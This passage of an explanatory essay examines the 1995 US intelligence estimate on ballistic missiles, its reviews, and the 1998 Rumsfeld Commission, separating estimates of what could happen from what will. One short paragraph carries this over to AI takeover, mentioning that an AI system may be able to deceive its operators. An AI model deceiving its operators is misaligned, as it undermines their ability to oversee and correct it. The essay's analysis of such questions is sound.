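# The 1998 Rumsfeld Commission and estimating threats by what could happen rather than what will

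## What is the difference between estimating what could happen and what will?

In 1995, US intelligence agencies judged that no country outside the declared nuclear powers would acquire, by 2010, a ballistic missile able to reach the 48 contiguous states or Canada. John McLaughlin, a senior official who oversaw such estimates, summarised this judgement at a public hearing, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Analysis on the Long-Range Missile Threat to the United States* (1996). In July 1998, an outside commission of nine members led by Donald Rumsfeld, a former secretary of defense, judged that countries such as North Korea and Iran would have the means to cause major destruction in the United States about five years after deciding to acquire them. The Rumsfeld Commission, formally the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, published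 this judgement in its *Executive Summary*.

Both judgements can be true. Suppose Iran and North Korea could each have built such a missile in five years, but neither decided to early enough to have one ready by 2010. Then the agencies were right that no new missile would arrive, and the commissioners were right about how quickly one could have. Similarly, a healthy adult could probably run a marathon within a year of starting to train, but most will not run one this decade.

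The judgements also differed in scope. The agencies' judgement was about the 48 contiguous states and Canada, though they thought the Taepo Dong 2, a North Korean missile then in development, might eventually be able to reach Alaska and the western end of Hawaii. The commissioners considered threats to any part of the country, including shorter-range missiles that an enemy might fire from a ship.

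### Three kinds of estimate

A *possibility estimate* is a statement of what an actor could achieve, usually under stated conditions, with no claim that it will happen. The Rumsfeld Commission made one when it judged that Iraq could develop a covert, ship-launched missile able to threaten the United States in a very short time. To refute this, a critic would have to show that Iraq lacked the means to develop such a missile, not just that it never did.

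A *conditional estimate* states what would follow if something else happened first. The commissioners judged that Iran could demonstrate a missile of intercontinental range within five years of deciding to proceed, and they added that Iran might or might not have made that decision already. The estimate therefore gives a period of time but not the date when it starts. If it is quoted without the condition, it becomes a forecast for 2003, which the commissioners did not make.

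A *likelihood estimate* states how probable an outcome is, in words or numbers. Late in 1995 the Central Intelligence Agency wrote to two senators that the prospect of a working North Korean intercontinental missile within five years was "very low". The letter appears in *Memorandum on the Ballistic Missile Threat* (Spence, 1996), by the Republican chairman of the House committee on national security, who thought the agency far too calm. The agencies' sentence about 2010 is also a likelihood estimate, because "will not" expresses a probability close to zero in words.

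Official documents mix all of these, sometimes within a sentence. McLaughlin told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that firing short-range cruise missiles from ships would be easier than building an intercontinental missile, and harder to detect, but that the agencies judged it unlikely. Someone who remembers only the first part of that statement will get a different impression of the threat than someone who also remembers the agencies' judgment.

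### How they fit together

No country builds or buys an intercontinental missile by accident. Somebody has to decide to have one, and the effort then has to succeed by the date in question. The probability of the threat is therefore a product:

P(threat) = P(decision) × P(success in time, given the decision)

A possibility estimate is a claim that a country has a greater than zero chance of succeeding if it decides to try. A conditional estimate gives the size of that chance, or the number of years success would take. Neither covers how likely the country is to decide to try. Only a likelihood estimate does, by multiplying the chance of that decision by the chance that the country then succeeds.

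In an invented example, a country has a 10 per cent chance of deciding early enough to build a missile by a target date and, if it does, a 60 per cent chance of finishing in time. The chance that it has a missile by that date is therefore 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06, or 6 per cent. From the same figures, one analyst could report that the country would probably have its missile if it tried, and another that there is a 94 per cent chance of no missile. If a new government raised the chance of a decision to 50 per cent, the chance of a missile would rise from 6 to 30 per cent, even though the country's technical ability had not changed.

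A claim about "no country" is also stronger than it looks. Give five countries the same invented 6 per cent each, treat them as independent, and the chance that at least one of them gets a missile is 1 − 0.94⁵, or about 27 per cent. (They would not really be independent, since countries of this kind sold one another missiles and parts.)

The two sides' headline judgements are compatible, but their views on one part of the formula, the chance of success given a decision to build, are not. The agencies thought this chance was low, and were confident about 2010 mainly for that reason. Robert Gates, a former director of central intelligence who reviewed their work, told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that they had thought intercontinental missiles technically infeasible for the countries concerned, and so had treated motive as relatively unimportant. The agencies did accept that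 a country with its own space rocket, such as Japan or Israel, could build an intercontinental missile within five years if it wanted one. The commissioners thought that countries whose missile industry was based on the Scud, an old Soviet short-range design, could do it in roughly the same time.

Decisions are hard to predict because, unlike factories and test stands, they may leave no visible trace, and the few people who make them can change their minds. Spence objected to the assumption that countries able to build long-range missiles, among them Japan, Ukraine and India, would continue not to want to, since few people had predicted the upheavals of the previous five to ten years. His objection is a good reason to be less confident about intent over fifteen years, but not to ignore it. A list of threats based on capability alone would have put Germany, Japan and South Korea, all American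 allies, near the top. The Rumsfeld Commission itself observed that all three could readily have acquired nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles but had not, and it credited American security guarantees and non-proliferation agreements.

Arguments about AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control that people cannot reverse, also divide into those about what could happen and those about what will. An experiment can show that a system is able to deceive its operators without showing its propensity to deceive them, meaning how readily it would do so in ordinary use.

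### What a National Intelligence Estimate is

The 1995 judgement came from a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the US intelligence agencies' formal joint judgement on a question, in which they record any disagreements. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts and outside specialists, is responsible for producing NIEs. According to the Congressional Research Service guide *Intelligence Estimates*, the process usually begins with terms of reference that define the issues and divide up the drafting. One or more analysts then write a draft, and senior officials from all the agencies review it together, which can take a long time. Eight agencies contributed to the 1995 missile estimate.

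An NIE covers foreign developments. It does not compare foreign forces with American ones or recommend a policy, so an estimate of the missile threat could not settle whether to build a defence against it.

The format also puts some pressure on analysts to write clear judgements. McLaughlin told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that readers want such judgements, and that analysts who add too many gaps, qualifiers and alternative outcomes get accused of waffling. He said nobody had accused this estimate of waffling. But a reader given a flat "no country will" cannot tell whether the chance is 2 per cent or 15 per cent, or whether the confidence rests on what other countries want or on what they can build.

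### From a Scud to an intercontinental missile

A ballistic missile burns its engines for the first few minutes of flight and then coasts, falling along an arc towards its target. The Rumsfeld Commission used the standard classes of range:

| Class | Range | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range | under 1,000 km | Iraq's Al Hussein, a modified Scud (600 km) |
| Medium-range | 1,000 to 3,000 km | North Korea's No Dong (1,300 km) |
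| Intermediate-range | 3,000 to 5,500 km | China's CSS-2 (3,100 km) |
| Intercontinental (ICBM) | over 5,500 km | a lightened Taepo Dong 2, as projected in 1998 (up to 10,000 km) |

The top class covers a wide span of ranges, and a missile that just qualifies for it would not threaten most Americans. The commission estimated that even a 10,000 km missile fired from North Korea would reach only the part of the mainland north-west of a line from Phoenix, Arizona, to Madison, Wisconsin.

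Most of the countries that worried Washington had started from the Scud, which Soviet engineers had derived from the German V-2 of the Second World War. A standard Scud flies about 300 km. In a textbook calculation that ignores air resistance, a missile needs a speed of about 1.7 km a second when its engine cuts off to fly that far, and about 7.2 km a second to fly 10,000 km. Kinetic energy increases with the square of speed, so each kilogram of warhead needs about eighteen times as much energy for the longer flight. A somewhat bigger Scud cannot supply that much energy, and the builder has new problems to solve.

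A long-range missile has to drop its empty lower section in flight and light the next engine, a step called staging, so that it does not carry dead weight all the way up. Its warhead needs a shell that survives the heat of re-entry, when it comes back into the atmosphere at several kilometres a second. Engineers use flight tests to find out whether the parts work together, and other countries can watch these tests. Gates told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that no country had ever developed a long-range missile with several stages without testing it, and that nearly every test programme for a new missile had lasted several years.

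Much of the argument about *warning time*, the time between detecting that a threat is being built and the threat being ready for use, depends on those tests. The agencies were confident that they would identify flight testing at least five years before any new country deployed an ICBM. The Rumsfeld Commission doubted that new missile powers would test so patiently, and pointed to the No Dong, which North Korea had deployed after what seemed to be one successful flight. But the No Dong is a medium-range missile, so it is weaker evidence about how a country would test a missile with several stages and an intercontinental warhead.

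### Missile defence and the treaty that limited it

The 1995 estimate might have interested only specialists if Congress and the president had not been fighting over whether to defend the whole country against long-range missiles.

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), usually called the ABM Treaty, barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building defences of their national territory. Each could keep two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at either. A 1974 protocol cut the two sites to one. The treaty also banned interceptors based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Its preamble presents limits on defence as a way to curb the race in offensive weapons, on the reasoning that a country builds more missiles if it fears that its missiles will be stopped.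 Either party could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States had chosen to protect silos near Grand Forks, North Dakota, but that site had been inactive since 1976, according to NTI, a nuclear-policy organisation, so in the mid-1990s the country had no working defence against even one ICBM.

This caused little trouble in the first years after the Cold War. The Congressional Research Service's *Ballistic Missile Defense and Offensive Arms Reductions* recounts that American programmes concentrated on shorter-range missiles like the ones Iraq had fired in the 1991 Gulf War. In 1995 the new Republican majority in Congress made national missile defence a central part of its case against President Clinton's defence plans. The Carnegie Endowment (1998) quotes an August 1995 letter in which two prominent Republicans, Jeane Kirkpatrick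 and Jack Kemp, called such defences technologically and economically feasible and blamed "outdated arms control treaties" for their absence.

Congress then added a requirement to the annual defence bill to deploy, by 2003, a system able to defend all 50 states. Clinton vetoed the bill on 28 December 1995. In his veto message (White House, 1995), he objected that the system was costly and answered a long-range threat that the intelligence community did not foresee in the coming decade. He also argued that it was inconsistent with the ABM Treaty and could lead Moscow to abandon other arms control agreements, as the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Vetoes of Annual Defense Authorization Bills* notes. The House failed to override the veto, and Congress dropped the requirement.

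Within weeks, on 21 March 1996, the Republican leaders Robert Dole and Newt Gingrich introduced the Defend America Act, which again set a deployment date of 2003, as Cirincione recounts in *Why the Right Lost the Missile Defense Debate* (1997). Its supporters proposed a system to stop a limited, accidental or unauthorised attack, not an all-out Russian one, as Thurmond (1996) described in *The Defend America Act of 1996*. The administration threatened another veto, and the White House's *Statement of Administration Policy* (1996) called a commitment to deploy unnecessary and possibly harmful to wider defence interests.

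A prediction about what other countries would do by 2010 had therefore become part of the argument over what the United States should build by 2003. Specter (1996), in *Opening Statement of Chairman Arlen Specter*, told his committee that administration officials had cited the estimate's key judgements to justify putting off a nationwide defence. Spence agreed that the decision should depend largely on the threat assessment, which is why he attacked the assessment.

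The administration's alternative, the "3+3" programme, allowed three years for development and then, if a threat had appeared, three more for deployment. Whether this was prudent depended more on how much warning there would be than on the chance of a missile by 2010. With five years' warning, the government could finish deployment two years before the missile was ready, if it acted promptly. But if a hostile country could complete most of the work on a missile undetected, the United States would have no defence when the missile was ready, however unlikely the agencies had thought it.

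## What did the 1995 estimate say, and what did its first reviewers find?

The dispute was over NIE 95-19, the CIA's *Emerging Missile Threats to North America During the Next 15 Years* (1995), which the agency did not release until 2024. In an opening note, the analysts said they had written it to support decisions about missile defence and had considered the motives, technology and economies of 18 countries. In 1996 the public knew it from a published summary and from officials' testimony. Richard Cooper, who chaired the National Intelligence Council, described it to Congress in February, and McLaughlin, his vice chairman for estimates, did so in December. McLaughlin's account is in the full record of the December hearing, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Analysis of the Long Range Missile Threat to the United States* (1997).

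Two military bodies had requested the estimate. The Ballistic Missile Defense Organization, the Pentagon's anti-missile office, asked about the missile threat to the United States. Space Command also asked about threats to allies and to American forces abroad, but the analysts left those out. The estimate covered fifteen years as a compromise, because twenty seemed too speculative and five or ten seemed too short to help the people who buy weapons.

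### Why the agencies expected no new missile

The agencies' main reason was that North Korea, which had the most advanced programme among potentially hostile countries, still had so much to do. McLaughlin told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that North Korea would need a new propulsion system, better guidance and control, and a series of flight tests to threaten the 48 contiguous states. The agencies had no evidence that it had begun this work or meant to. They thought no other potentially hostile country could build an ICBM able to reach any part of the United States by 2010.

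A country could avoid much of this work by buying a missile. The agencies expected nobody to sell one, because every country with ICBMs had agreed to follow the Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 set of matching export policies, and because the missile might later be aimed at the seller. Help with parts and expertise was harder to predict. Spring (1996), in *Flawed Intelligence Report No Guide for Missile Threat*, a critique for the conservative Heritage Foundation, noted that the analysts' published summary called foreign assistance a "wild card" that could speed up a programme. The analysts had allowed for some assistance when estimating their dates and still concluded that no new country would have an ICBM.

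James Woolsey, another former director of central intelligence, thought the 1995 estimate had allowed too little for foreign help. Cooper had testified that such help introduced "some uncertainty" into the timelines, and Woolsey replied that this was putting it mildly. The Soviet Union had not exported its ICBMs, but Russia, China and North Korea were now exporting missile technology.

The agencies thought that countries with their own space rockets, such as Japan, Israel and India, could build an ICBM within five years. Since they also judged that no new country would have one by 2010, they must have expected these three not to want one. The 1995 analysts therefore distinguished between what a country could do and what it would do. But their forecast that no new country would have an ICBM covered both North Korea, which they thought unable to build one in time, and Japan, which they thought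 unwilling.

David Osias, who oversaw the drafting, told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that there were numbers behind that sentence. The head of the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization had asked for the earliest dates one could reasonably expect, so for each country the analysts tried to find a range of dates with about a 90 per cent chance of containing the right one. That left a 5 per cent chance that the missile would arrive before the range began. Every range began after 2010, even before the analysts considered motive, money and the absence of any visible programme, which lowered the chance further. Osias conceded that this work was somewhat subjective and that the estimate did not include it.

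"Will not" is a fair summary of a chance below 5 per cent for one country, but it is less fair for several countries together, because the small chances add up. Readers of the estimate could not take this into account because the analysts had not printed the 5 per cent limit.

### The General Accounting Office review

Spence asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government work for Congress, to check the quality of the analysis. GAO's *Foreign Missile Threats* (1996), published in August, compared NIE 95-19 and two 1993 estimates, NIE 93-17 and NIE 93-19, with five standards for an objective estimate. GAO did not make its own assessment of the missile threat.

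| Standard | NIE 93-17 (1993) | NIE 93-19 (1993) | NIE 95-19 (1995) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put numbers on the certainty of key judgements, without overstating it | For one judgement | No | No, and overstated the main one |
| Identify assumptions explicitly | In one case | No | Only a minor one, about Iraq |
| Explore "alternative futures" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Allow dissent | 2 dissents | 23 dissents | 12 dissents |
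| Note important gaps in knowledge | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The auditors compiled these standards from a CIA guide to analysis and the published views of three commissions and nine current or former intelligence officials. They could not find out whether the agencies had official standards.

The reviewers' main criticism was of the headline judgement that no country outside the major nuclear powers "will develop or otherwise acquire" the missile in question. They read this as a claim of 100 per cent certainty. Yet the analysts had warned at the start of "substantial uncertainties" and listed gaps in what they knew about foreign plans. They were also more cautious elsewhere. The Heritage Foundation's *Assessing the Intelligence Community's Report on the Missile Threat* quotes them calling North Korea only "unlikely" to obtain the technology for a longer-range operational ICBM.

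McLaughlin said in his defence that he had expected people to read the sentence as a judgement because it stood under the heading "Key Judgments". He thought the reaction might have been milder if the analysts had written "we judge that no country will". That wording would have made clear that the sentence was an opinion, but it still wouldn't have given readers any odds.

GAO also listed claims that the analysts had presented as judgements but supported so thinly that the auditors counted them as assumptions. One was that no country would sell an ICBM, which the analysts supported with a single paragraph. Another was that three countries, which the auditors did not name, would not be interested in an ICBM able to reach the United States, although all three were rated "high" in technical ability and economic resources. The forecast for these countries therefore depended on their intentions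 rather than their abilities, and the auditors found no body of evidence to support it.

The auditors used "alternative futures" to mean less likely developments that would dramatically change the estimate, such as countries ceasing to honour the export regime. The analysts had disclosed that they left out alternative economic and political futures. Osias accepted the criticism, though he said they had to limit the scope somewhere to finish. He also argued that everything in the document was unlikely, so ship-launched cruise missiles and converted space rockets were a kind of alternative scenario. But those examples varied the weapons, while the auditors wanted to know what would happen if the politics changed. Over fifteen years a friendly government can fall, as Iran's did in 1979.

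The Defense and State Departments refused to show the auditors their records, and the director of central intelligence declined to cooperate, saying that other bodies in Congress were responsible for overseeing intelligence. This seriously limited the review, because the auditors could judge what the analysts had written but not what else the analysts knew or why they had chosen their words.

### What had changed since 1993

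Many critics believed that the agencies had reversed themselves. In a Senate debate on 31 January 1996, one senator complained of a "dramatic conversion" (Congressional Record, 1996). He said that the agencies had warned a year earlier of a nuclear attack within five years, and now saw no problem for fifteen.

The auditors concluded that the 1993 and 1995 judgements were worded very differently but did not contradict each other. The main difference was that the 1993 analysts had more often mentioned bad outcomes they thought unlikely. Davis (1996) added in *Foreign Missile Threats*, his Senate testimony on the review, that mentioning such outcomes could make readers more concerned about missile threats.

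If analysts believe there is a 10 per cent chance that a hostile country will have an ICBM by some date, they could write that it will probably not have one, or they could describe how it might get one and put the chance at 10 per cent. Both express the same belief, but a senator who reads the second is likely to worry more. The agencies' wording shifted in this way between 1993 and 1995. According to GAO, the CIA told the House Armed Services Committee in November 1993 that the probability of any other country acquiring a missile able to strike the continental United States within fifteen years was "low". Two years later, the agencies wrote "will not" instead.

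Some of the change was probably real. One department had dissented from the ICBM forecasts in NIE 93-19, and in 1995 all the agencies accepted a main judgement very similar to that department's view. Osias acknowledged small delays in some projected dates but thought they were to be expected. If analysts set an earliest plausible date correctly, it will turn out to be too early about nineteen times in twenty, and they will have to move it later as time passes. McLaughlin added that the 1993 estimates were about other subjects, and that their dates were for when countries might begin to develop an ICBM, not when they might finish one.

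The public could not check any of this because the wording of the 1993 judgements was still classified. The auditors did report that the 1993 estimates were each more than three times as long as NIE 95-19 and supported their judgements more convincingly.

### The Gates panel

Congress also ordered an outside review. The director of central intelligence chose Gates to lead a panel of seven. Its members included Richard Armitage, a Pentagon official under President Reagan; Janne Nolan, who had worked on President Clinton's transition team; and the physicist Sidney Drell. The panel's unanimous conclusions appear in the CIA's *NIE 95-19* (1996).

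Unlike the auditors, the panel members received briefings from the analysts and saw their background material. They concluded that the agencies had a stronger technical case on ICBMs than the estimate presented, and called this omission perhaps the estimate's most serious deficiency. The analysts could have pointed out that China had taken more than 20 years to develop its CSS-3 missile, and India more than 15 to develop a satellite launcher, although both had far greater resources than North Korea. They could also have explained that a country that secretly obtained every important part would still struggle for a long time to make the parts work together, even with foreign engineers.

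The panel therefore agreed that the United States was unlikely to face such a threat before 2010, a conclusion that the Rumsfeld Commission disputed in 1998. But the panel was more cautious than the estimate. Its members wrote "unlikely" instead of "will not", and they limited the judgement to missiles that a country had developed and tested itself, even if it had used foreign parts and advice. The estimate had also said flatly that no country would "otherwise acquire" an ICBM. The panel did not confirm that statement, and it did not rule out that a change of policy in Russia or China might lead to the sale of a complete missile.

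They were harsher about how the agencies had prepared the document. The original drafter had left, the first draft was poor, and after months of delay the analysts finished in a rush in the autumn of 1995. McLaughlin, who had been vice chairman for estimates since July, warned on 12 October that the analysis was too thin. A senior review panel gave the same warning on 28 November, and the panel considered the changes that followed superficial. Osias told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that the analysts had rushed mainly because a member of Congress had written to ask where the estimate was.

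The panel also called it "foolish from every possible perspective" not to consider Alaska and Hawaii more fully, and noted that an attack on Hawaii had brought the United States into the Second World War. McLaughlin found this criticism puzzling, since the key judgements did mention both states. Woolsey replied that the headline judgement excluded them, although a threat against Honolulu would be as useful for blackmail as one against Kansas. He compared the estimate to a finding that the police are safe because local criminals cannot blow up their headquarters.

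### Feasibility for one missile, motive for another

The panel's sharpest criticism was that the analysts had been inconsistent. They had dismissed ICBMs because a hostile country could not build one in time, but had dismissed ship-launched cruise missiles because no country would want to use them.

This is not strictly a contradiction, because either a lack of means or a lack of motive is enough to make a threat unlikely. But the analysts had studied means much more carefully than motive. They discussed only briefly why a country might want long-range missiles, and considered only deterrence and prestige. The panel traced this to the Cold War, when technical specialists wrote the estimates of Soviet forces, and those forces were so large that few policymakers minded the neglect of Soviet purposes. The judgement about cruise missiles, however, depended entirely on motive. The analysts thought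 there were better ways to deliver a weapon of mass destruction, but the panel members had thought of several reasons why a country might choose cruise missiles.

Motive also affects what is feasible, so a country's chance of success can change with its aims even if its factories stay the same. In the panel's example, a missile meant to hit somewhere in Tehran needs much less accurate guidance than one meant to hit a military base there. A government that only wanted to intimidate the United States might even assemble something that looked like an ICBM and never test it.

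Woolsey told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that Iraq had surprised the agencies in the 1980s by firing modified Scuds at Iranian cities. Its engineers had enlarged the fuel tanks and reduced the payload, and he recalled only one test flight. He thought a country might strap several small boosters together and add a biological warhead, which could be much lighter than a nuclear one. Osias answered that his team had considered lighter warheads, and that these extended the Taepo Dong 2's range a little without changing the basic conclusions. McLaughlin added that a country would hardly build an ICBM to deliver a biological weapon when Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had attacked Tokyo with chemicals without using a missile. Iraq's example shows that a country can quickly extend a short-range missile's range, but not that it can do the same with an ICBM.

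The panel thought the analysts should also have asked what would happen if an adversary took a route they did not expect. It recommended a Red Team of inventive technical people to look for ways a missile threat could appear before 2010, and to keep looking. Gates specified that its members should come from outside the intelligence agencies. The team would estimate what was possible, and policymakers could read its estimates beside the agencies' view of what was likely. Woolsey wanted young engineers to go further and build what they could from parts on the international market.

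Gates had seen the agencies miss unexpected routes to a weapon before. They had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme partly because their experts did not think Saddam Hussein would use calutrons, which were outdated devices for enriching uranium. Gates claimed that every major error in an estimate over the previous 30 or 40 years had come from forecasting a single outcome. He did not go through the cases to support this sweeping claim, but NIE 95-19 did forecast a single outcome.

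Gates also warned against forcing a Red Team on the agencies, and wanted them to commission it themselves. In 1976 a presidential advisory board had set up a "B team" of outside experts to reassess the Soviet threat. Analysts suspected that the board had chosen the team's members for their views, and Gates thought the analysts' resentment set back the use of outside critics by a decade.

### The charge of political influence

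Some Republicans in Congress blamed the estimate's faults on the White House, which they said had wanted a reassuring answer. According to Spring, the administration had cut the budget for national missile defence by about 80 per cent in 1993 and might have wanted an intelligence assessment to justify the cut. The key judgements became public during the Senate debate on the defence bill, a few weeks before Clinton vetoed it. Spring wrote that the assessment might have been "cooked" and that GAO was trying to find out, but GAO's auditors did not examine whether anyone had interfered.

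The Gates panel looked for evidence that the estimate had been politicized and found none. Its members concluded that the analysts had based their views on the evidence, and they called it irresponsible to attack the analysts' integrity merely because one disagreed with them. They faulted senior managers for being too little involved. Nobody had warned the analysts how politicians might use the estimate, and the result was "politically naive". Gates had no obvious reason to protect the administration, since he told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that it was "absurd" for the United States to be unable to stop even a single stray missile.

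The critics were not persuaded. Cerniello's *Panel Upholds NIE Assessment of Ballistic Missile Threat to U.S.* reported that Curt Weldon, a Republican congressman, complained to Gates that the panel had never heard from the members of Congress who alleged political interference. The complaint was fair, and the panel's published report does not explain how its members looked for interference. Weldon also argued, in the *Letter from Weldon to Gates*, that the estimate's "faulty framework" itself suggested political influence, but haste and poor supervision, both of which the panel had documented, could equally explain it. At a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing held, by his own count, four and a half years after the veto, a Republican senator was still calling the estimate "politically skewed."

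There is better evidence that politicians overstated the estimate's findings after the analysts had finished it. When Clinton vetoed a defence of all 50 states, he said the intelligence community foresaw no long-range threat in the coming decade. But the agencies' statement that "no country will" did not cover Alaska or Hawaii. Woolsey thought the analysts might well have given a plausible answer to a narrow question, but said that if the president had drawn his general conclusion from it, that was "a serious error".

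## How did the Rumsfeld Commission reach its conclusions?

Congress wanted a new estimate of the missile threat, which was neither the GAO auditors' job nor the Gates panel's. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1997, it created a commission to "assess the nature and magnitude of the existing and emerging ballistic missile threat". The members had six months from their first meeting, according to the Rumsfeld Commission's *Executive Summary of the Report* (1998). They first met on 14 January 1998 and delivered 307 classified pages on 15 July. The public received a 27-page summary, so outsiders can follow the reasoning only through that and the commissioners' later comments.

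### Nine members and what they could see

Republican leaders in Congress nominated six of the nine members and Democratic leaders nominated three. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, then appointed them all. The Democrats chose Lee Butler, a retired general who had led Strategic Air Command; Barry Blechman, an arms control official under President Carter; and Richard Garwin, a physicist who had helped build the American hydrogen bomb. The Republicans chose Rumsfeld; Woolsey; Paul Wolfowitz, a dean at Johns Hopkins University; William Graham, a former science adviser to President Reagan; William Schneider, a State Department official under Reagan; and Larry Welch, a former Air Force chief of staff.

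At least one commissioner, Woolsey, had already made up his mind about the 1995 estimate, since he had criticised it before the Senate. In *What we did*, Garwin (1998) traced the commission's origin to members of Congress who disliked the estimate, many of them because it gave no reason to deploy a national missile defence at once. He was nonetheless impressed by Rumsfeld, whom he had not known before, and found him fair and very attentive to detail.

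Rumsfeld insisted that every commissioner agree to every word. Members could add footnotes, preferably with at least two members supporting each one, but none did. The agencies, by contrast, had recorded 12 dissents in the 1995 estimate.

A commission can more easily be unanimous about what could happen than about what will. A commissioner who gives North Korea a 5 per cent chance of building an ICBM and one who gives it 60 per cent can both sign a statement that it could build one. Wolfowitz and Garwin both signed the report, but in 2002 Wolfowitz told the PBS programme Frontline that the threat was "very real", while Garwin wondered whether a bankrupt North Korea was likely to "get its act together".

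The commissioners also knew things that most analysts did not. Rumsfeld told the Senate Armed Services Committee (1998) that they had received 200 briefings from more than 300 people. Intelligence agencies keep their most sensitive information in compartments, each open only to people with a specific clearance. The commissioners could see all the compartments that concerned missiles. Graham believed that almost no one else could, except the director of central intelligence and one or two of his most senior colleagues.

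In an unclassified letter about the intelligence agencies, the Rumsfeld Commission (1999) wrote that it once brought together a dozen or more analysts to compare missile programmes across countries, and found that few of them had the same information as the commission. After another briefing, a two-hour one, a manager told the commissioners that most of what they had just heard was incorrect because the briefers had not had access to the relevant compartments.

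Some of the difference between the commission's conclusions and the agencies' therefore came from information rather than method, and some came from timing. Garwin noted that the 1995 analysts had relied largely on data from the 1980s and early 1990s, while the commissioners had three more years of observations. An outsider cannot tell how much each contributed.

### The threat without the response

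Congress did not ask the commissioners whether to build a missile defence, and they took no position on it. When the Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked for their personal views in October 1998, Blechman favoured a limited defence and changes to the ABM Treaty that Russia would accept. Graham thought the treaty made effective defence impossible.

Garwin wanted to keep the analysis of a threat separate from the analysis of how to respond to it. He accepted everything in the report and still opposed the missile defence system then under development. He expected an attacker to prefer biological weapons, which are simpler to make than nuclear ones. The missile could release the agent in many small bomblets soon after its engines stopped, and the planned interceptors could not stop them. A nuclear attacker could hide the warhead inside a large balloon, so that an interceptor would hit the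 balloon instead. The defence would not detect a short-range missile fired from a ship.

Garwin proposed to rely mainly on deterrence, since any country that attacked the United States would suffer devastating retaliation. If that seemed too risky, ships near North Korea might intercept its missiles while their engines were still burning. This would require Russia's agreement because of the ABM Treaty. A reader could accept Garwin's view of what North Korea could build and reject these proposals, or the reverse.

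The commission's remit was also narrow, so its members considered only ballistic missiles that threatened the 50 states and did not compare them with cruise missiles or smuggled weapons. Garwin thought it would be far cheaper to bring a nuclear weapon into a harbour aboard a ship. Policymakers needed to know whether missiles were the threat most worth spending money on, but they could not learn this from the report.

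### Three questions

The Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States presented its method as an addition to the usual one, in which analysts start from what they know about a programme's current state. The commissioners asked three questions:

1. What do we know about a country's missile industry, its efforts to obtain foreign help, and the scale and pace of its programme?
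2. What do we not know about each of these?
3. Could a country "intent on posing a ballistic missile threat" get what it needed by trade, on the black market or by espionage, and then leave as little time as possible between the United States noticing the threat and the missile being ready?

The last question takes the country's intent for granted, in effect setting the chance of a decision to 1, and leaves only the chance of success to estimate. It also assumes that the country will choose its path partly to shorten American warning time. This is a sensible way to produce a conditional estimate, but the estimate doesn't show how many countries have that intent.

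The commissioners looked at inputs as well as outputs. Analysts can observe outputs, such as flight tests and production rates, only once a programme is fairly advanced. Inputs include foreign experts, hurried construction above and below ground, money that a country could have spent on other things, and the extra cost and delay that a government accepts to keep its work hidden. Inputs appear earlier and show how much a government cares about a programme, but they are a poorer guide to whether the missiles will work.

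The commissioners then compared the histories of the North Korean, Iranian, Iraqi and Pakistani programmes to see which country had solved which problem, and with whose help. In April 1998 Pakistan launched the Ghauri, its version of North Korea's No Dong. Nothing in Pakistan's own record would have led an analyst to expect it. Garwin told the Senate Armed Services Committee that data from such a test could also flow back to North Korea.

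The commissioners also worked from hypotheses. Garwin wrote that they asked what a country would need in the 1990s to acquire long-range missiles, and looked for facts that supported or contradicted the idea that it was doing so, rather than collecting all the facts and then asking what they meant.

As an example, Graham told the Senate Armed Services Committee that Iran had obtained technology for the RD-214, a Soviet engine used in a medium-range missile and a space rocket. The commissioners asked the agencies how far an Iranian missile with this engine might fly. By Graham's account, officials replied that they did not ask that kind of question unless they saw Iran building such a missile. The commissioners therefore paid outside engineers to do the calculation, then included the results in their report.

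This is a good example of a possibility estimate. Engineers knew how the engine performed, so they could work out what it would do in a larger rocket, and the answer would help anyone watching for signs of such a rocket. But the calculation was not evidence that Iran was building one.

### Counting what is left

The biggest change was in how the commissioners measured a country's progress toward a long-range missile. Welch told the Senate Armed Services Committee that analysts traditionally added up what a country had done to judge how far it had got. This method had worked for assessing the Soviet Union. The commissioners instead asked "What's left?", meaning what work remained that the country could not get from somebody else. They measured how close it might be to the missile's first flight.

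Suppose a country needs an engine, a body, a way to separate stages, a guidance system and a heat shield, and analysts have seen only the first two. By the traditional count it has two parts out of five. But if a friendly country has already solved staging, and the guidance system and heat shield are for sale, all that is left is to put the parts together and fly the missile. The estimated date moves forward by years, although nobody has observed anything new in the country itself. (The Gates panel had warned that putting the parts together would itself take a long time.)

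The method therefore depends heavily on countries getting foreign help. The commissioners had good evidence that such help was common. China had sold Saudi Arabia complete CSS-2 missiles, Russia was helping Iran, and North Korea was supplying both Iran and Pakistan. Rumsfeld doubted that any country had developed a ballistic missile entirely by itself since Robert Goddard, the American rocket pioneer. However, the examples in the public summary involve shorter-range missiles, parts and expertise, and do not show that a country could buy everything it needed for an ICBM.

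The commissioners admitted that their approach required analysts to go beyond what the hard evidence "unequivocally supports". They thought the alternative was worse, because when analysts had confined themselves to what they knew, their assessments had lagged two to eight years behind important programmes and had missed some programmes completely. In their 1999 letter, the commissioners added that many analysts they met had been unwilling to estimate anything beyond the evidence in hand.

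These lags are a serious criticism of the agencies, but they reflect only one kind of mistake, because analysts can measure a lag only for a programme that turned out to exist. The commission's method is more likely to produce the opposite mistake, in which analysts project rapid progress and the programme then stalls. Judging which method was better would require counting both kinds of mistake, and the public summary has figures only for the lags.

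The commissioners also assumed that a country determined to have a long-range missile would do its best to hide its progress. Rumsfeld told the Senate Armed Services Committee that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. That is too strong, because the better the agencies are at detecting missile work, the more their failure to find any suggests that there is none.

Suppose an analyst begins by thinking there is a 30 per cent chance that a country has a secret ICBM programme. If the agencies would detect such a programme 80 per cent of the time, and they find nothing, the chance should fall to about 8 per cent:

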